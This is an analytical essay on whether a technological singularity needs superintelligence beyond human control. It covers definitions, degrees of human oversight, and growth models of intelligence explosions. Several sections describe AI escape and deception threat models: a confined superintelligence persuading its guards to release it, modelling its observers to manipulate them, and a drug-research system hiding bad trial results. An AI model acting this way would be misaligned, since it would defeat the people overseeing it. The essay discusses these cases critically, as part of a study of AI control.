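# Does a technological singularity require superintelligence outside human control?

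## What is being claimed about the singularity and human control?

A technological singularity is a hypothetical future change in civilisation, driven by greater-than-human intelligence, that is so fast or so deep that earlier rules and forecasts stop applying. Writers have never agreed on an exact definition. Most accounts involve an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems design better AI systems and each round of improvement helps the next. The expected result is superintelligence, a system that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every kind of thinking. As a rough measure, Chalmers (2010) says in *The Singularity*, a philosophical analysis of the idea, that a superintelligence is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

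Some people who hope for a singularity think only a superintelligence that nobody directs or limits can bring it about. They look forward to a posthuman future, in which beings or societies descended from humans or built by them have abilities far beyond those of present humans. Others think such a superintelligence could end or close off human futures, and they want humanity either to keep control of it or not to build it. The two groups can easily misunderstand each other because "singularity" and "control" each have several meanings.

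### How the idea arose

The inventor Ray Kurzweil traces the word "singularity" in *The Six Epochs*, the first chapter of *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). Mathematicians call it a singularity when a function grows past every finite limit, as 1/x does when x approaches zero. Astrophysicists borrowed the term for the centre of a black hole, where density is infinite in theory.

The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam applied the term "singularity" to history in 1958, in *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, a memoir of his friend, who had died the year before. Ulam recalled a conversation about how technology was advancing faster and faster, which seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which life could not go on in its familiar form. Later writers often quote the sentence as von Neumann's own words, but Ulam wrote it as a summary of their conversation. The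 summary does not mention thinking machines.

In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, the statistician I. J. Good (1962) imagined building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then one with that of a baby, then one with that of a baby Newton. People would educate the last machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Good expected an "explosive development in science" to follow, with great advances in medicine every month, and guessed that this would happen in 1978. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) gave the argument its now widely quoted form. It defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, and an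 "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good thought that humanity's survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early, but attached a condition about keeping it under control to the famous claim that it would be the last invention people need ever make.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, used the word "singularity" for this prospect in a 1983 magazine article and then in a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium. That paper, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), predicted greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and Vinge said he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. The paper lists four routes. Single computers might become superhumanly intelligent, large networks might "wake up" together with their users, links between people and computers might become close enough to make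 the users superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain directly. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity, and thought that without it there would be only a glut of technical riches that nobody properly absorbed. He also called the change a runaway "beyond any hope of control", a phrase on which much of the later argument depends.

Kurzweil made the idea popular and changed its emphasis. He defines the singularity as a future period of technological change so rapid and deep that it irreversibly transforms human life. In his account, growth rates stay finite, and the change looks like a rupture only to people who have not enhanced themselves. He expects humans and their technology to merge into a civilisation that is "still human" although it has left its biological roots behind. Müller's survey chapter *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) gives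 Kurzweil's predicted date as 2045. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* finds that this date rests largely on extrapolating computer hardware and on a guess about how much machine computation would disrupt human society.

This merger complicates any question about human control, because if a superintelligence is partly made of people, it is not obvious who would be controlling whom. Two of Vinge's four routes also involve human brains. Most of the dispute concerns separate AI systems, where people and machines are easier to tell apart.

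### Three schools

By 2007, people were using "singularity" for several different theses. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI risk, separated them that year in *Three Major Singularity Schools*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog. Each school makes a modest core claim and a much stronger one.

The core claim of Kurzweil's accelerating change school is that people underestimate future change because they expect it to roughly match what they have seen in their own lifetimes, whereas technological progress builds on itself and speeds up. The strong claim adds that this change follows smooth curves, usually exponential, so forecasters can predict fairly precisely when a given technology will arrive.

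Vinge's school, the event horizon, is named after the boundary of a black hole, past which no outside observer can see. Human brains have produced all social and technological progress so far. The school's core claim is that once technology improves on those brains, the future will become different in kind and far stranger than most science fiction. Its strong claim is that the future will also become absolutely unpredictable, because a person would have to be as intelligent as a superhuman mind to know what it will do, just as they would have to play at the level of the chess computer Deep Blue to know where it will move.

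The intelligence explosion is the school of thought associated with Good, and Yudkowsky also belongs to it. Its core claim is that intelligence produces technology, so if technology can produce minds smarter than any human, those minds will be better at making still smarter ones. Its strong claim is that, as in a nuclear chain reaction, each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, and the process reaches superintelligence before it meets physical limits.

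Yudkowsky argued that the core claims support one another but the strong claims contradict one another. Moore's law, for example, is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at regular intervals. Suppose a forecaster extends it past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to describe the year 2099. A strict believer in the event horizon will object that nobody can forecast what such minds will do. A strict believer in the explosion will object that progress would outpace Moore's law, since designers who think at the speed of transistors would have replaced designers who think at the speed of neurons.

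Chalmers sorted the uses differently, from loose to strict. In a loose sense, "singularity" means any ever faster technological change with unpredictable consequences. In a very strict sense, speed and intelligence go to infinity. Suppose each generation of machines needs two years of its own working time to build a successor that is smarter and twice as fast. The generations then take two calendar years, one year, six months and so on, and infinitely many of them fit into four years. As Chalmers says, known physics rules that out, but progress might still reach the physical limits. Chalmers placed Good's intelligence explosion, perhaps the core sense, between these two, whether or not speed and intelligence become infinite.

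In Chalmers's version of the argument, there will be human-level AI, soon afterwards AI beyond the human level, and soon after that superintelligence. He qualifies each step with "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as war or a decision not to go ahead. An explosion in this sense may therefore be possible and still not happen.

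Other definitions include more conditions. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* defines it as a radical break in history that is set off by AIs comprehensively more intelligent than humans, takes perhaps a decade at most, and has outcomes that are practically impossible to foresee.

### Four degrees of human control

Human control means the lasting ability of people to direct, correct or stop a system. It comes in degrees. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025), a survey study of public attitudes, describes the usual picture as a spectrum, from people making every decision to AI systems operating without human intervention. Four points on such a spectrum matter for the singularity. An AI system running a drug-research programme could illustrate all four. It would pick diseases, design molecules, order laboratory work and plan trials.

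With step-by-step approval, the system proposes actions and people decide whether to take them, so the programme can go no faster than people approve its steps. For example, a chemist signs before the laboratory makes a new compound, and a committee signs before anyone tests it on an animal. Engineers call this having a human in the loop. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026), a paper on how to set up software agents, defines the term as human approval of every consequential action before it runs.

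With standing correction, the system acts on its own while people keep the power to step in. A team watching the programme can halt a trial, change the target disease or shut the whole thing down. This is usually called having a human on the loop. It works only if the system is what AI researchers call corrigible, meaning that it lets people correct it or shut it down. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act similarly requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk systems while those systems are in use.

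The situation is different when people set the goals once and then cannot intervene. For example, a team might instruct a system to develop safe and affordable treatments for dementia and to run no trials without consent, and then start it. The team would still have influence, perhaps more than any humans before it, because its instructions may go on shaping events long after its members die. But it could not add anything it forgot to include at the start.

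In the most extreme case, people have no influence over the system. They did not choose its aims and cannot change them. The programme may keep curing diseases or may use its laboratories for something else, and people can only observe which it does.

People are in control under step-by-step approval and under standing correction. They are not in control in the other two cases, and a superintelligence in either of those is an unconstrained superintelligence, meaning one that people can no longer direct, correct or stop, whatever its goals. The term applies equally to a machine that faithfully carries out its makers' original wishes for ever and to one with alien purposes, though people tend to think of the second.

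Two other ways of talking about control are easy to confuse with this one. Engineers say a human is "out of the loop" when an agent acts alone with occasional guidance. If the drug team goes home for the weekend, it is out of the loop until Monday, but it still has standing correction as long as it can return and switch the system off. The degree of control depends on what people are able to do, and they can gradually lose that ability even if nobody removes the off switch. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) describes a passive loss of control, in which important decisions pass to AI systems because of competitive pressure and people's trust in the systems' judgment.

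The other scale comes from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy and concerns how a system treats orders. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, imagines a passenger telling a self-driving car to stop. Under explicit control, the car stops at once, in the middle of the highway. Under implicit control, it pulls over at the first safe place. Under aligned control, it works out that the passenger probably wants a restroom and drives to the next rest stop. Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for an order and stops at a gym because it believes the passenger could use a workout. The car makes more of the decision at each step, but the four labels don't specify whether the passenger could overrule it. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence* is stricter and counts full delegation as loss of control, because the system would then pursue goals autonomously and no longer follow human commands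 or intentions. The two readings differ over a delegated car that still has a working brake pedal.

### Aligned and controlled

Alignment is the match between a system's goals and what people want or value. An aligned system and a controlled one would both normally do what people hope for, but a system can be aligned without being controlled, or controlled without being aligned.

Suppose the drug programme targets the right diseases, respects consent, and weighs side effects as a good doctor would, but its makers can no longer stop it. It is aligned but uncontrolled. Now suppose the system aims to maximise the number of drugs approved and would hide bad trial results to do so, but an alert team catches it each time and makes it start again. That system is controlled but misaligned. Patients might do well under either system for a while, in the first case because its aims are good and in the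 second because the team keeps catching the bad behaviour.

*Position* (2026), which argues that AI safety requires controllability, makes much the same distinction. Alignment shapes what a system does by default, while controllability concerns whether the system remains subject to explicit authority when its default behaviour is unsafe, inadequate or disputed. The paper treats both as necessary for increasingly capable agents, and acknowledges that control raises the problem of who gets the authority to interrupt. "Human control" of the drug programme, for example, could mean control by a public regulator or by one company's chief executive. Müller makes a related distinction between a narrow "control problem", how people can remain in control of a system once it is superintelligent, and the wider problem of making sure that the system turns out well by human standards, which some writers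 call value alignment. Solving the wider problem might or might not keep people in charge.

### Three claims in one question

A person who says that a true singularity requires superintelligence outside human control may be saying any of three things.

1. The definitional claim: a singularity is uncontrolled by definition, so a transformation that people could still steer or stop would not deserve the name.
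2. The practical claim: runaway progress needs AI that is free of human limits, because human direction would slow it down or hold it back.
3. The value claim: a good posthuman future needs such AI, because a future that people kept under their control would be worse, or would never become posthuman at all.

The definitional claim is about what "singularity" means, and the evidence for it is how writers have used the word. Müller's chapter, for example, describes the singularity as the point from which AI development is "out of human control and hard to predict". The practical claim is causal and concerns how fast research can go, what slows it, and what people can oversee. Evidence about usage or causes can't settle the value claim, because that claim also depends on what makes a future good.

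A health minister could accept the definitional claim and reject the other two. She uses "singularity" as Müller does, so she wouldn't apply the word to anything that people can still stop. She also believes that a drug programme could make a century of medical progress in a few years if thousands of AI researchers improved their own successors, overseen by a board that could correct or halt them. She hopes that her grandchildren will live for centuries with minds far sharper than hers, and sees no reason why that would require removing the board. She would therefore agree that a singularity requires superintelligence outside human control, but she would oppose building one because she thinks that everything she wants is available without it.

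Someone who holds the practical claim and thinks that a good posthuman future depends on runaway progress must also accept the value claim. But a person might hold the value claim for a different reason, such as that people would use their control badly, and still think that runaway progress is possible under human control. The practical claim alone does not imply any recommendation, so one reader will conclude from it that people should let AI go free and another that nobody should build it.

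Experts who expect superintelligence soon also disagree about whether humans will control it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert statements into three doctrines. The dominance doctrine holds that the first builder of superintelligence gains overwhelming power over everyone else. The extinction doctrine holds that humanity loses control of superintelligence and probably dies out or becomes permanently powerless. The replacement doctrine holds that AI takes over much human work without overturning civilisation. The dominance and extinction doctrines largely agree about how fast AI will advance, but disagree about whether the builders of superintelligence will be able to control it.

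In late 2026, people who deploy AI face these questions in their work. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* examined a public collection of agent set-ups and found human approval in 36 percent of them, mostly where an action is destructive, financial or otherwise has effects outside the system. The leaders of the companies that build the strongest systems are arguing in public over whether people should ever choose to give a superintelligence lasting authority.

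## Is a singularity beyond human control by definition?

Some definitions of "singularity", including Müller's and Wikipedia's, make loss of control part of the word's meaning. Elias, who calls the term imprecise, quotes Wikipedia's definition of a hypothetical event in which technological growth "accelerates beyond human control" and changes civilisation unpredictably. Under these definitions, a controlled singularity is a contradiction in terms. It is less clear whether the writers who shaped the idea meant this, or whether loss of control follows from something else they meant, such as unpredictability or superintelligence.

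Elias doubts that the Wikipedia definition identifies an event. Individuals have little say in how society develops, society produces technology, and nobody controls the whole process, so technological growth may have escaped human control decades ago. Technology still needs people, though. If they all vanished, Elias expects data centres would rust and driverless cars would run out of charge. The objection is fair for technology as a whole, but an operator can have or lack control over a particular AI system regardless of what society does.

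### What Good and Vinge wrote

Alan Turing distinguished greater intelligence from loss of control as early as 1951. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes a passage in which he supposes that machines might think more intelligently than people, and that people might still keep them "in a subservient position" by turning off the power at strategic moments. Turing expected this to humble the species, but he treated it as possible.

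Good's line about the last invention applies only if the machine is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Barrat points out in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that people who quote the passage almost always leave out this condition. Chalmers, for example, ends his quotation just before it.

Good's docility condition applies only to part of his prediction. He thought that the intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" happen, whether or not the machine was docile. Docility matters to whether people could then stop inventing. Good's explosion could therefore happen with or without human control. *The singularity claim*, an online argument map, gives a different interpretation of Good, in which creating the first ultraintelligent machine is the singularity if the machine is not docile enough. But Good never used the word "singularity",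 as Barrat notes, and his sentence does not define one.

The condition is a weak plan for staying in control. Barrat takes it to mean that people would not know how to control the machine until the machine told them. They would have to trust its advice before they could control it. That plan might well fail, but it involves no contradiction.

Loss of control makes more sense as Vinge's prediction about the singularity than as part of his definition. He does describe the change, as seen "from the human point of view", as a runaway beyond any hope of control, and then says it is fair to call "this event" a singularity, which sounds like a definition. But he goes on to argue that people could not confine a superhuman machine, and he would not need that argument if the singularity were uncontrollable by definition. He also asks readers to suppose that people "could tailor the Singularity", and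 considers what they should then ask for.

Vinge was arguing against Eric Drexler, a nanotechnology theorist who thought people could confine superhuman devices with physical barriers or rules and use their results safely. Vinge asks the reader to imagine being under house arrest, with a narrow data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. A year of the prisoner's thinking would take about half a minute of the masters' time. He says the prisoner, given some years to think, could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally lead to freedom. He also expects rules inside the machine's mind to fail, because rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine clearly less able than unrestricted ones, and competition would favour the unrestricted ones. These are claims about speed, persuasion and competition, and any of them could be false without changing what "singularity"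 means.

Vinge also says that an ultraintelligent machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees. But rabbits did not design humans, a difference Vinge partly concedes later in the essay, where he calls people "the initiators" and says they are free to set the initial conditions. He compares this to starting an avalanche, where it may not be clear which nudge is the right one.

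Vinge's essay also allows for a singularity through amplified human minds, which some of the people involved might direct. He had hoped this route would be clearly safer, but concluded only that it might give people more options. One of his reviewers warned that it could create "a rather sinister elite", and was evidently worried about who would be in control rather than that nobody would be.

### From unpredictable to uncontrollable

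Unpredictability is part of many accounts of the singularity, and it offers another way to defend the definitional claim:

1. After a singularity, people cannot predict the future.
2. People cannot control what they cannot predict.
3. Therefore, a singularity under human control is a contradiction.

The first step depends on how much "cannot predict" covers. In 1993 Vinge wrote that science fiction writers increasingly felt an opaque wall across the future. He claimed less five years later, in a debate on an email list for people who hoped technology would overcome human limits. In *Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (1998), his point is only that superhuman intelligence looks achievable and that the progress it brings would be "qualitatively less understandable" than earlier advances. He adds that this leaves the form of the posthuman world entirely open. The economist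 Robin Hanson, who had hoped for something more specific to discuss, replied that Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes will come when there are superhumans.

Hal Finney, a programmer who took part in the same debate, argued that some predictions would hold even across an enormous gap in intelligence. A butterfly understands nothing of human society, but it avoids large animals, and this works well enough as a prediction about humans because some would try to catch it. People might likewise foresee a few simple things about posthumans. The example makes unpredictability a matter of degree, but it gives little reason to think people could stay in control, since butterflies do not control humans.

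The second step is false as it stands. Yudkowsky explains why with a chess example in *Belief in Intelligence*, an essay on the website Read the Sequences. He does not know what move the former world champion Garry Kasparov will make. He can only guess the move that looks best to him, and he would guess the same move for a lesser grandmaster. Yet he expects Kasparov to beat that grandmaster. This is a substantive prediction because a vast number of possible final positions would prove it wrong. He can make it because he knows what Kasparov is trying to achieve and believes that Kasparov is good at achieving it.

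Another example in the essay comes closer to control. Yudkowsky is in an unfamiliar city, and a friend drives him to the airport. He cannot predict any of the turns, but he can predict that they will arrive, which is the outcome he wants. Similarly, a hospital could ask a superintelligent research system for a drug that clears a particular protein from the brain, even if no chemist there could follow how the system designed it.

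Stopping a system can take even less foresight. A passenger can get out at the next corner without knowing the route, as long as the driver stops when asked.

This reply works only where people can say what outcome they want and recognise it when it comes. Chess qualifies because its rules define a win that is easy to check, but nobody can define a good human future that precisely. Caleb Rudnick (2019), in *On the Logical Impossibility of Solving the Control Problem*, imagines a superintelligence that decides the most ethical act is to release a gas that blocks every human feeling except happiness. Anyone who judged the outcome by happiness alone would consider it a success.

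Even when a goal is clear, it may be hard to check whether it has been met. The hospital can test whether the protein has gone, but it may take thirty years to find out whether the drug also damages patients' judgment, and by then millions of people may be taking it. The forecast about Kasparov also depended on knowing his goal. If he had secretly agreed to lose, Yudkowsky would have predicted the wrong result just as confidently.

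A better version of the second step would be that people cannot control a process if they cannot specify or check its outcome and cannot stop it. That is plausible, but whether people would be in that position depends on the system and what they ask of it, not on the definition of a singularity. Even the argument from computability theory that no general procedure can verify every program is about what people can check rather than what "singularity" means.

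### A sealed singularity

Chalmers considers an extreme form of containment, which he calls a "leakproof singularity". People would create AI in a simulated world whose laws let nothing leak out. Systems in that world might build better systems over many cycles, up to superintelligence. People outside would watch them and decide whether to give them access to the real world. This would still be a singularity in his core sense, an intelligence explosion. In a later reply to his critics, Chalmers again defines the word without mentioning control.

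Chalmers concludes that a fully sealed singularity is "impossible, or at least pointless". An AI system is useful or interesting to people only if it affects them. At the very least they must observe it, and observing it lets information out. People could also choose to release the system. If it can talk to them, it can describe the diseases it would cure and the lives it would save in the coming months if they let it out. A superintelligence could study human psychology to learn what would persuade them. He thinks that if it can communicate with people and wants to leave, it will.

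Even if people refused to talk to it, a superintelligence that had read human texts could model its observers and behave in ways that led them to release it. People would therefore have to stop information from leaking in as well, including any quirks in the simulated world that revealed something about its designers. Chalmers thinks even this would almost certainly fail against a superintelligence.

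If a singularity is a change in civilisation, a perfectly sealed one is a contradiction, because an explosion that never affects civilisation cannot change it. This rules out isolation but not control, since people can control things without isolating them. Engineers, for example, control a power station while it is connected to the grid and supplying a whole city.

Chalmers still recommends partial containment for early systems that are not yet superintelligent. People could study them in virtual worlds, slow them down if they looked dangerous, and lower the barriers in stages if they looked helpful. He also describes a "cautious intelligence explosion", in which designers give the first systems a strong aversion to creating successors, so that people can examine each generation before deciding whether to build the next. He calls this very far from foolproof. But an intelligence explosion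 in which people approve every generation is not a contradiction in terms.

### Rudnick's attempted proof

Rudnick makes the boldest version of the definitional claim. He argues that superintelligent minds are uncontrollable by definition, so humans could not control one in any possible world, however good their engineering. His proof has ten steps, which reduce to four:

1. A superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than every human.
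2. A human who controls it must be able to limit what it can do.
3. Anyone who limits what a superintelligence can do is at least as intelligent as it is.
4. A human who controlled one would therefore be at least as intelligent as it is, which contradicts the first step.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but the third step is not part of any usual definition of superintelligence. Rudnick himself gives an example of a less intelligent organism controlling a more intelligent one. The fungus *Ophiocordyceps* makes an infected ant bite a leaf high in a tree, where the fungus grows out of the ant's body and infects other ants. It seems to act on the ant's muscles without changing what the ant wants. Rudnick replies that his premise covers only superintelligences. He suggests there may be a threshold of intelligence above which only an equal can impose limits, but admits that nobody knows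 why there should be one.

Rudnick's main support for the premise is an analogy with AlphaZero, a chess program that no human can beat in a fair game. A human might win by cheating, such as by taking days over each move while AlphaZero had minutes, or by getting help from a stronger computer. He says that in the real world the only rules are the laws of physics, which neither side can break, so control is a contest between one intelligence and another. However, neither of these cheats breaks a law of physics. Developers can pause a system and spend months inspecting it. They can use other AI systems to help, and they decide what hardware it runs on. Those advantages may not be enough to control a superintelligence, but a definition can't establish that they would fail.

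Rudnick also cites an experiment in which Yudkowsky played an AI confined to a text link and twice persuaded the person guarding him to let him out. This is some evidence that confinement is hard, but Rudnick should not need it if the conclusion follows from definitions.

He then considers two objections. Designers might give a human-level system a goal that it kept as it improved itself, just as Gandhi would refuse to press a button that made him willing to kill. Or a superintelligence might consent to human limits. Rudnick accepts that these cases threaten his third step, and responds by narrowing what counts as control. His revised premises concern only "significant" limits, which would not exist without human intervention and which last as long as the machine does. The Gandhi-like system's goal doesn't qualify because it might change, for example if a cosmic ray flipped a bit in the system's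 mind. Nor does a superintelligence's consent, which it could withdraw at any time.

With this change, Rudnick builds much of his conclusion into the word "control", and the proof still does not work. He says that nobody could know that the limit would last, but this does not show that it could not last. A claim about every possible world is false if the goal survives until the machine's end in even one of them. His standard would also rule out familiar kinds of control, such as an elected government's control of an army that has the force to overthrow it and could stop obeying it tomorrow. People still call this civilian control and distinguish it from military rule.

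Rudnick is right that humans do not control a system if its designers set its goals once and can never revisit them. People could keep directing a corrigible system, however, for as long as it stayed corrigible.

### Control as a design choice

Zeki Doruk Erden (2025), in *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity*, also calls current AI "inherently uncontrollable", but attributes this to how engineers build it. A neural network learns by adjusting a huge number of parameters across densely connected units. Engineers can take apart almost any other machine and understand its components, but they cannot do this with a neural network, so they cannot reliably modify one part of what it has learned. Erden proposes a different design approach, drawing on research into how organisms develop and evolve, and thinks it makes an AI-driven singularity a realistic prospect.

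If this is right, how much control people have depends at least partly on what they choose to build. The same research programme might produce both a singularity and machines that people can understand and change. Erden's approach is still a proposal, though, and understanding a machine does not guarantee control over it. An engineer may fully understand a missile and still have no way to call it back. One developer's choice also does not bind others, which was Vinge's worry about safety rules. These are serious reasons to doubt that people would keep control, but they do not make a controlled singularity contradictory.

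### Which combinations are contradictory

Two of the stronger senses of "singularity" conflict with some kinds of control. If the future is absolutely unpredictable, nobody can have a working stop button, because its owner could predict that pressing it would stop the system. The system also couldn't reliably keep a goal, because that would allow some prediction.

The other conflict arises if infinitely many generations of machines fit into a finite time. In Chalmers's four-year example, 4/2ⁿ years remain after *n* generations. After sixteen generations, about half an hour is left, with infinitely many generations still to come. People could not approve them all even if each approval took a second. They could halt the process before the end, but in the final moments they would be too slow to choose at which generation it stopped.

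In the table, "consistent" means only that a combination involves no contradiction. It may still be impractical or dangerous.

| Sense of "singularity" | Step-by-step approval | Standing correction | Goals set once | No human influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ever faster change that people understand less well | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| Intelligence explosion, as in Good and Chalmers | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
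| Absolutely unpredictable future | Contradictory | Contradictory | Contradictory if the system keeps the goals | Consistent |
| Infinitely many generations in a finite time | Contradictory | Consistent until the final moments | Consistent | Consistent |
| Development beyond human control, as in Müller | Contradictory | Contradictory | Consistent | Consistent |

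## Would human approval of each step prevent runaway progress?

A singularity under human control may be logically possible but never happen, because people are slow. A chemist who must approve every new compound can review perhaps a few dozen a day, however many an AI system proposes. The practical claim that a singularity requires superintelligence outside human control assumes that such delays would prevent runaway progress. Simple growth models can test this assumption by showing how much delay runaway growth can withstand.

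### Research without people

Let A be the capability of AI systems, and suppose that AI does all the research that improves it. A simple model of the process is

dA/dt = c·A^(1+φ)

The left side is the rate at which capability rises, c sets the overall pace, and φ (phi) describes how each gain in capability affects the next. More capable systems do more and better research, which raises φ, but researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first, which lowers it.

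When these two effects cancel out, φ is zero and capability grows exponentially, by the same percentage every year. The percentage falls over time if φ is negative and rises if φ is positive. If φ is positive, capability also becomes infinite at a finite time, a pattern called hyperbolic growth. Dividing both sides by A^(1+φ) and integrating gives A^(−φ) = A₀^(−φ) − c·φ·t, where A₀ is the capability at the start. The right side reaches zero when t = 1/(c·φ·A₀^φ), and A^(−φ) can be zero only if A is infinite.

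Here are three cases with A₀ = 1 and c = 1 per year:

| φ | Capability after t years | Time to double | Time to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/(1 − t) | 6 months | 9 hours short of one year |
| 0 | e^t | 8 months | 7 years |
| −0.5 | (1 + t/2)² | 10 months | 61 years |

The doubling times are so close that a few months of data would hardly be enough to distinguish the cases, but by the end of the first year the outcomes are very different. With φ = 1, capability goes from a thousand to infinity in the last nine hours of that year. Doublings would soon take less than a microsecond, too short for a signal to cross a large data centre, let alone for anyone to train a new system. The equation reaches infinity because nothing in it slows the process down, so this result is not a forecast. Progress would keep accelerating until it reached a limit the equation leaves out, such as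 the supply of chips or energy.

In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted this hyperbolic curve to world population and got an infinite number of people in 2026. The population at the end of 2026 is a little over eight billion. The philosopher David Thorstad uses the example as a warning in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), noting that population did shoot up for much of the twentieth century, from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, but that growth then slowed.

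### Do ideas get too hard to find?

Thorstad thinks the singularity hypothesis needs much stronger evidence than its supporters have offered. A positive φ now is not enough, because growth would have to keep accelerating until machines exceeded people by as much as people exceed mice. Chalmers, for example, supported the hypothesis by pointing out that Alan Turing's modest lead in design ability over the average person made the difference between inventing the computer and inventing hardly anything. Harris, who summarised Thorstad's paper for the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the objection that this may show that greater intelligence produced large gains at one moment in history, but an explosion needs it to keep doing so at every later stage.

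Thorstad's best-documented reason for doubt is that research gets harder. He compares it to fishing in a pond where the easily fooled fish are caught first. After adjusting for inflation, a billion dollars of research produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but less than one in the 2000s. Semiconductor research became eighteen times less productive between 1971 and 2014, and Moore's law continued only because companies put in far more labour and money.

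The semiconductor figures support Thorstad's argument less than they seem to. Chips doubled in capacity about 21 times over those 43 years. If that took an eighteen-fold rise in research effort, each doubling needed only about 14 percent more effort than the one before. If the chips had been doing the research, so that each doubling of capacity also doubled the effort, each doubling would have taken about 57 percent as long as the last. If the first had taken two years, infinitely many doublings would have fitted into less than five years. In the equation, φ would be about 0.8.

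The weak point is the assumption that doubling capacity doubles research. Thorstad cites a study by Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential improvements in hardware brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction. The number of transistors in the best circuits grew about 33 million times, from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became that much more intelligent. If each doubling of capacity adds only a fixed amount to research ability, the acceleration eventually dies out.

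One reader of Harris's summary replied that standard growth models already assume ideas get harder to find, and still predict hyperbolic growth if AI can do most economically useful tasks and people can turn economic output into more AI workers. The reply cites work by the economic modellers Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. If it is right, hyperbolic growth doesn't require individual systems to become much smarter, because a company that makes its software twice as efficient can run twice as many copies on the same chips. A defender of the paper answered that diminishing returns are only one of its five reasons to demand a strong argument, not a decisive objection.

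Historical evidence doesn't rule out a positive φ, but it doesn't show that φ would stay positive across many orders of magnitude. The answer depends a good deal on how much useful research the extra copies could do, which depends on what else they need.

### Chips can hold up research too

AI systems that do AI research mostly need computers to experiment on. In *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, a note from the research organisation Forethought, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) distinguish three feedback loops: AI could improve its own software, chip technology, or chip production. The software loop needs no new factories, so it could probably start soonest.

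*Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) examines only the software loop, in which AI improves the algorithms used to build AI. It finds that past progress in algorithms is consistent with a loop strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. But training a new system from scratch takes months, and testing an idea often takes a lot of computation. If a company had a thousand times as many AI researchers but no more chips, most of them might be left waiting for computing time.

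Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, takes a rough formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the speed of AI research is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. With the same chips, a thousandfold increase in labour would make research about 45 times faster. The gain would be smaller if chips and labour replace each other less easily than the formula assumes.

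Eth and Davidson think there are ways around both obstacles. For example, better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for experiments and training runs, so progress could ease the limits on further research. This is plausible, but chips would still matter because the experiments that find better algorithms have to run on them.

### Adding people

Suppose that people must do a share h of each research cycle at their usual speed, and AI does the rest s times faster. The cycle as a whole then speeds up by

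1/(h + (1 − h)/s)

Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. Suppose a cycle takes 100 weeks, five of them for human decisions. If AI does the other 95 weeks' work a thousand times faster, that part takes about sixteen hours, and the whole cycle takes a little over five weeks, about 20 times faster than before. If human decisions took only one of the original 100 weeks, the cycle would become about 91 times faster. Even with infinitely fast AI, the speed-up could not exceed 1/h, where h is the fraction of the original cycle spent on human decisions. That limit is 20 in the first case and 100 in the second.

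If each generation of AI requires a fixed amount of human work, capability cannot become infinite in a finite time. For example, if that work takes five weeks, only about ten generations fit into a year, and ten finite improvements cannot add up to an infinite one. But if each generation were twice as capable as the last, ten generations would still multiply capability about a thousandfold.

A tenfold speed-up may be enough for a singularity. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expect AI to bring a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. People could keep almost a tenth of the work in every cycle and still allow a tenfold speed-up, if AI did the rest almost instantly. Anyone who would call a century of progress in a decade a singularity should therefore reject the claim that human approval of each step would by itself prevent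 one in practice.

But controlling the research is easier than keeping up with its results. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the tenfold case to living through 1925 to 2025 while awake for an hour and forty minutes a day. A board that approves every generation of an AI system may stay in charge of it without giving legislatures any more time to deal with what that generation invents.

The delay also depends on how much needs approval. The five weeks could cover a single decision about whether to build the next generation. Approving every step can take far longer. If a cycle contains 10,000 consequential actions, one person would need about four working weeks to approve them at a minute each, or five years at an hour each. A company could hire more reviewers, but the amount to review may grow too. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times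 as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and that human code review became a new bottleneck.

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, simulated the effect of approval on agents that look for improvements by testing hypotheses. In a digital setting, a superintelligent agent finished 8.6 times sooner than an ordinary one. When 10 of the problem's 100 dimensions required a slow authorisation, it finished 2.8 times sooner. The gap shrank because the delay was large relative to the superintelligent agent's short schedule but small relative to the time the ordinary agent already lost to wasted effort. The agents differed only in how well they chose what to test, so the exact figures would not carry over to AI that also works faster.

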